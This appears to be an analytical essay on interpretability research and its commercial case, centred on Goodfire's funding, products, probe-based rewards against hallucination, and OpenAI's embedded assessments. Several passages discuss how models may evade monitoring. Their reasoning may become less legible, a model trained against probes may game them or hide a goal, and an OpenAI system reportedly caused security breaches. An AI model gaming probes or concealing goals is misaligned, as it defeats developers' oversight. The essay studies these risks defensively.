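Google DeepMind's team had already lowered its ambitions. When Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced their turn to "pragmatic" interpretability in December 2025, they proposed to pick safety problems where their skills gave them an advantage and to measure progress on tasks with testable results. They still allow curiosity-driven research, provided it has a time limit and ends with such a task to check whether it led anywhere. They also recommend "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, probes, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new methods only if those fail. Under this rule, the team could solve a safety problem without using much interpretability.

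Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey writes that it used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues to do some basic science, including research on how training in one situation affects behaviour in others. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" from one situation to another.

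The two teams differ over how long the simple methods will remain useful. DeepMind's rule is that researchers should try reading a model's written reasoning before they build anything more complicated. Lindsey is concerned that this reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

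If this continues, internal methods could become more valuable even without improving, because the baseline they are compared against would get worse. That would strengthen the case for funding interpretability research. But more of what a model does would also be accessible only through these methods, which makes their failures in *AuditBench* more worrying.

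## Market evidence: funding, products and customers

The last step of the investors' argument is that understanding models is worth money and that shareholders get some of that money. Goodfire, the best-funded interpretability company, is the best test of this because interpretability is its main business. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

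### From a seed round to talk of $5 billion

Goodfire raised $7 million within months of its founding, according to Contrary Research, which is part of a venture capital firm. In April 2025 it raised another $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic also investing. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

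Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Anthropic is not among the named investors, but the list ends with "and others", so it may have invested again.

The Information reported the largest figure in November, in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. During the summer, OpenAI's staff had been struggling to explain how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, the startup. Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal, according to the summary of the report in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

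So the price under discussion was at least four times the February valuation. But nobody has paid either sum for the company. In February the investors bought about 11% or 12% of it, and the valuation comes from multiplying up. They didn't have to think that Goodfire would probably succeed, either:

10% × $12.5 billion + 90% × $0 = $1.25 billion

An investor who gave Goodfire a nine in ten chance of ending up worthless could still have considered the price fair.

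Decart, a three-year-old start-up that has nothing to do with interpretability, is a useful comparison. Its software makes AI models run faster on different chips. *Why Amazon might pay billions for Decart* (Bishop, 2026) describes talks over a deal at around $7 billion, though Decart hadn't disclosed its revenue. If buyers in 2026 were considering such prices for very different young AI companies, $5 billion for Goodfire is weak evidence about interpretability in particular.

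### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

The two companies did reach a smaller agreement. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. The other three are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, all of which evaluate AI systems.

In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the main objective of Goodfire's work is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Goodfire's researchers will use Goodfire's own platform, and their findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Apollo, by contrast, will publish its conclusions in two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment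 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment for both OpenAI and the public.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. That makes it less useful to outsiders who want to know whether OpenAI's models are safe. But contract work is more interesting for step 5, because it means a leading laboratory wants these tools for its own training runs. OpenAI doesn't mention a fee or an end date in its passage on Goodfire.

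It is also unclear how much the researchers will see. Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

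### Ember, Silico and the customers

Goodfire's first product, Ember, came out in December 2024. It used sparse autoencoders to let developers search for features in two of Meta's Llama models and turn those features up or down. Goodfire removed features for harmful content before the release and asked safety researchers who wanted to study them to apply for access.

When Goodfire announced its 2025 funding round, it described Ember as giving "direct, programmable access" to a model's "internal thoughts". Google DeepMind's team had turned away from sparse autoencoders a month earlier, and Goodfire has since shifted from them to studying the geometry of a model's activations. Balsam and McGrath explain the shift in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

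Contrary Research lists Ember's prices, which allow a rough estimate of what a customer was worth. Using the larger model cost $1.90 per million tokens, and each organisation could process at most 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who ran Ember at that limit day and night for a year would have paid:

50,000 × 525,600 minutes = 26.28 billion tokens

26,280 million tokens × $1.90 = about $50,000

Goodfire would need 1,000 such customers to bring in $50 million a year, and its $1.25 billion valuation would still be 25 times that revenue. Large customers may have negotiated other terms. Still, sales of Ember at list prices can't explain the valuation, so investors must have been paying mostly for what Goodfire might sell later.

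Goodfire's current product, Silico, is a platform for examining and changing a model during and after training. It includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* calls this agent "the model neuroscientist". Ho says in *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* that agents can now do much of the interpretability work that Goodfire's staff used to do, and that before this, customers could not have used such a platform by themselves. The research firm Verdantix says Silico comes as a Mac application for individual researchers and as a version that companies install on their own systems, with some consulting. Goodfire asks interested companies to request early access.

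Goodfire has named quite a few organisations that it works with:

- The Japanese technology company Rakuten has used its tools to detect personal data in several languages, an example that a Goodfire speaker gives in AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*.
- Apollo Research and Haize Labs, another company that tests AI systems, were early users of Ember.
- The Arc Institute, Prima Mente, Radical AI and Mayo Clinic work with it on scientific or medical models.
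- Microsoft is also on its list of partners.

Goodfire calls most of these organisations partners, which can mean paying customers, research collaborators or organisations trying the product for free. But SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls Prima Mente one of Goodfire's first customers. Neither funding announcement gives revenue, the number of paying customers or how many renewed, and Goodfire does not appear to have published these figures elsewhere. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether step 5 is working even for Goodfire, the company best placed to show it.

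### Rewards read from a model's activations

Goodfire's most detailed public demonstration concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts. Reinforcement learning could reduce them by rewarding true statements, but somebody has to check a huge number of claims during training. A large model with web search can do it, at considerable cost. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes on the activations of Google's Gemma-3-12B:

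1. Gemma answers questions that call for many facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out the claims in its answers, looks them up on the web and labels each one as supported or false.
2. The researchers train one probe to find claims in Gemma's text and another to estimate whether a claim is false, using Gemini's labels as the answers.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma reconsiders it and may write a correction or a retraction.
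4. Two more probes, also trained to imitate Gemini, score these corrections and retractions. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring ones more likely.

The researchers estimate that scoring the first 300 steps of training with the probes cost $3,818 in computing, and that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much.

The result that Goodfire advertises is a 58% drop in hallucinations, but that is for the whole system:

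| System | Drop in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained Gemma by itself | 10% |
| Untrained Gemma, with the probes flagging claims and corrections inserted into the answer | about 31% |
| Trained Gemma, with corrections kept separate from the answer | about 31% |
| Trained Gemma, with corrections inserted into the answer | about 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 possible corrections each time | 58% |

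Inserting corrections helps partly because they stay in Gemma's context as it writes, making it more careful or at least keeping it from building on the first mistake. More than half of the reduction in hallucinations required no reinforcement learning. Goodfire nevertheless said in its funding announcement that it had halved hallucinations with "interpretability-informed training". The result is still a success for interpretability, because the untrained system also relies on probes, but training alone would not halve a model's hallucinations.

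The system also leaves many errors. Of every 100 false claims the trained model produces, the probes catch 56 and miss 44. Of the 56 caught, the system fixes about 12, retracts about 20 and mishandles about 24.

Prasad and colleagues compared the probes with the simpler method of prompting Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. With 256 corrections to choose from, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. This suggests that Gemma's activations hold information that it can't express in its grades. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma was only prompted, so some of the gap may come from that training.

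A bigger weakness is that Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the final results. If it tends to mark true claims about obscure people as false, for example, the probes will learn the same error, and Gemini will then count the absence of those claims as progress. The researchers ruled out some other ways the number could be misleading. The trained model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks and made nearly as many checkable claims per answer (63.4 against 63.6), although this fell to 59.1 with corrections inserted. Having people check a sample of the claims by hand would have been a more independent test.

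### Whether training on a signal ruins it as a check

Many safety researchers worry that a model trained to satisfy a probe may learn to do so without becoming more truthful. Developers would then have lost a tool that could have helped them detect the problem. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way.

To prevent the model in training from raising its reward by rearranging its own activations, Goodfire runs the reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the text the model in training has written. The model in training can then raise its reward only by writing different text. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports that the probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations afterwards. The company takes this as evidence that changing behaviour was easier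 for the model than changing its representations, though the comparison used a single training run.

The frozen copy doesn't remove the danger completely, because the model could still learn to write false statements that the copy classifies as true. If the statements are about history or biology, someone can catch this by looking up the facts. A developer trying to train away a hidden goal would have no independent record of the model's goals to check, so a fall in the probe's readings could mean either that the goal was gone or that the probe no longer detected it.

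A robotics study shows that a reward taken from inside a model can rise without improving performance. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* found that some sparse-autoencoder features in Octo, a model that controls robots, were associated with successful attempts in a small pilot. The system then chose action sequences that scored highly on those features. The scores were far above those of random choices, but the robot succeeded no more often. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The study involved no training, so the model could not have learned to game the scores. Raising them did not help because the features were not causes of success.

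McGrath's plans go beyond rewards to breaking each training update down into labelled features, so that a developer can choose which ones to keep. For example, a model trained on correct sums written in pirate slang will get better at arithmetic but also start talking like a pirate. The developer could keep the arithmetic and reject the slang. Deleting the "pirate" direction from the update doesn't work, because the model still learns the slang in another way. He writes that other algorithms do work, and that Goodfire's current methods can shape relatively simple behaviours.

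Developers who use interpretability to train models may need different techniques to audit them. McGrath suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. This would help if the two sets fail for different reasons. Two probes that rely on the same direction in the activations could fail together, and nobody has shown how different the techniques would have to be.

### What Goodfire found in scientific models

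Goodfire also studies models trained on scientific data, hoping to extract knowledge that people don't have yet. Its first large project was with the Arc Institute, whose model Evo 2 was trained on DNA. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on one of the model's layers and found features for biological structures, such as the boundaries between the protein-coding and noncoding parts of a gene. Biologists had already mapped these structures, so the result was a useful check on the method but not a discovery.

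Goodfire also worked with Prima Mente, whose model detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments circulating in the blood. According to SiliconANGLE, Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, which the scientific literature had not linked to the diagnosis. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. In *Understand and debug your AI model*, Goodfire also reports that feedback from a model's internals produced about 30% more viable candidate materials with the desired properties.

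Claims like these are much easier to test than claims about an AI's hidden goals. Another laboratory can measure fragment lengths in new patients and see whether they predict the disease. Goodfire's funding announcement doesn't cite such a replication, and a "candidate" material may never prove useful. If the findings hold up, drug companies might pay well for more of them. That would support step 5 and the broader claim that people can learn things by looking inside models. It would not show that anyone can make a frontier language model safer, since researchers studying a model of DNA fragments don't have to worry that it is deceiving them.

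### Why a gain on Anthropic shares would prove little

Anthropic, by contrast, makes money by selling access to Claude. It publishes much of its interpretability research and has given away the code for the J-lens. The research could still pay for itself by winning customers who need explanations, helping engineers repair faulty training data, or preventing an expensive accident. These benefits might not appear as interpretability sales, so they would be hard to find even in detailed financial accounts.

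A shareholder could therefore make a lot of money without learning whether the NeuroAI thesis was right. Suppose an investor starts out thinking that it has a 50% chance of being true. Anthropic's value would rise with a probability of 80% if the thesis were true and 70% if it were false, because customers want Claude's coding and writing in either case. After a rise, the chance that the thesis is true becomes:

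(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 53%

Even if the shares have gone up tenfold, the investor should be only three percentage points more confident. A fall would be similarly uninformative, since a price war or a chip shortage could cause it.

Comparing customers or companies would give better evidence that customers value interpretability. One example would be banks choosing Claude over an equally capable model at the same price because Anthropic could explain Claude's decisions. Another would be a price premium that lasted until a rival offered the same explanations. If Anthropic and OpenAI both gain, the most likely common cause is general demand for AI.

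### How much to discount commercial claims

Interested parties make most of the commercial case for interpretability, and even the rise in Goodfire's valuation partly reflects the judgment of existing investors. B Capital, which led the 2026 round, had already invested in 2025, as had Menlo, Lightspeed and several others. Existing shareholders gain on paper when a new round values the company more highly, but these investors had also seen more of the business than outsiders and were risking new money.

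Contrary Research puts the market for "explainable AI" at about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion by 2030, and adds drug discovery as a possible further market. The estimates don't separate out spending on examining activations, which could be a small share of the total. Much of the money could go on simpler tools that score which inputs mattered to a decision, or on documents for regulators.

Companies also choose which demonstrations to publish. Prasad and colleagues handled this better than most by labelling their cherry-picked examples, adding randomly selected ones and putting full answers online. Goodfire's product pages list successes but not the number of projects that produced nothing useful. A buyer would want a success rate for Silico, like the one-in-four rate that Anthropic's researchers disclosed for their attribution graphs.

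Another problem is that companies seldom quantify what they mean by "understandable". Goodfire wants AI that people can understand, debug and shape "like software". A programmer can usually find the line that caused a bug, change it and run the tests again. Goodfire's hallucination project reduced Gemma's errors, but the researchers can only suggest possible reasons why the model doesn't already use the information that the probes detect.

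In his essay, McGrath finds most proposed benchmarks for interpretability unconvincing and prefers to test whether the tools make training produce the desired result. This is easy to measure and close to what customers care about, but it measures control rather than understanding. An opaque method that reduced hallucinations by 60% would beat Goodfire's 58% on this test, so a company that followed it strictly might end up selling very good training methods that provide little understanding of the models.

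Private investors have nonetheless paid for work that philanthropists could hardly have afforded. Goodfire's 2026 round alone was about 50 times the Foresight Institute's annual budget for AI projects. Some of the results are public, including the study of neurons in Qwen, so outside researchers could check that study and correct its headline figure even though interested parties had funded it.

Customers can also check whether interpretability products work. A company like Rakuten can run a probe and an ordinary classifier on the same messages and keep whichever finds more personal data for less money, without having to trust Goodfire's account of why the probe works. Many companies may be making these comparisons, but they help outsiders only if somebody publishes them, and a vendor has little reason to publicise the ones it loses. Renewal rates would be a reasonable substitute for published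 comparisons.

The interest from rival laboratories is harder to dismiss. Anthropic has one of the strongest interpretability teams in the world and still bought a stake in Goodfire. OpenAI, which employs people who can judge the technical claims, considered spending billions. Both are unlikely to have been misled by a polished demonstration. But OpenAI's interest is better evidence of a need than of a solution, because it came while staff were trying to explain security breaches, and people with an urgent problem will try methods that may not work. The Information reports that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work, so part of the attraction may have been a few researchers and their ideas rather than a product.

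Goodfire's work inside OpenAI could produce better evidence than any of the prices. METR is due to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. If Goodfire examined the same run and found a serious problem that METR and those monitors had missed, and OpenAI changed the training because of it, that would show that interpretability can alter a decision. Goodfire has promised to publish findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's description of the work doesn't commit Goodfire to reporting the problems it misses.
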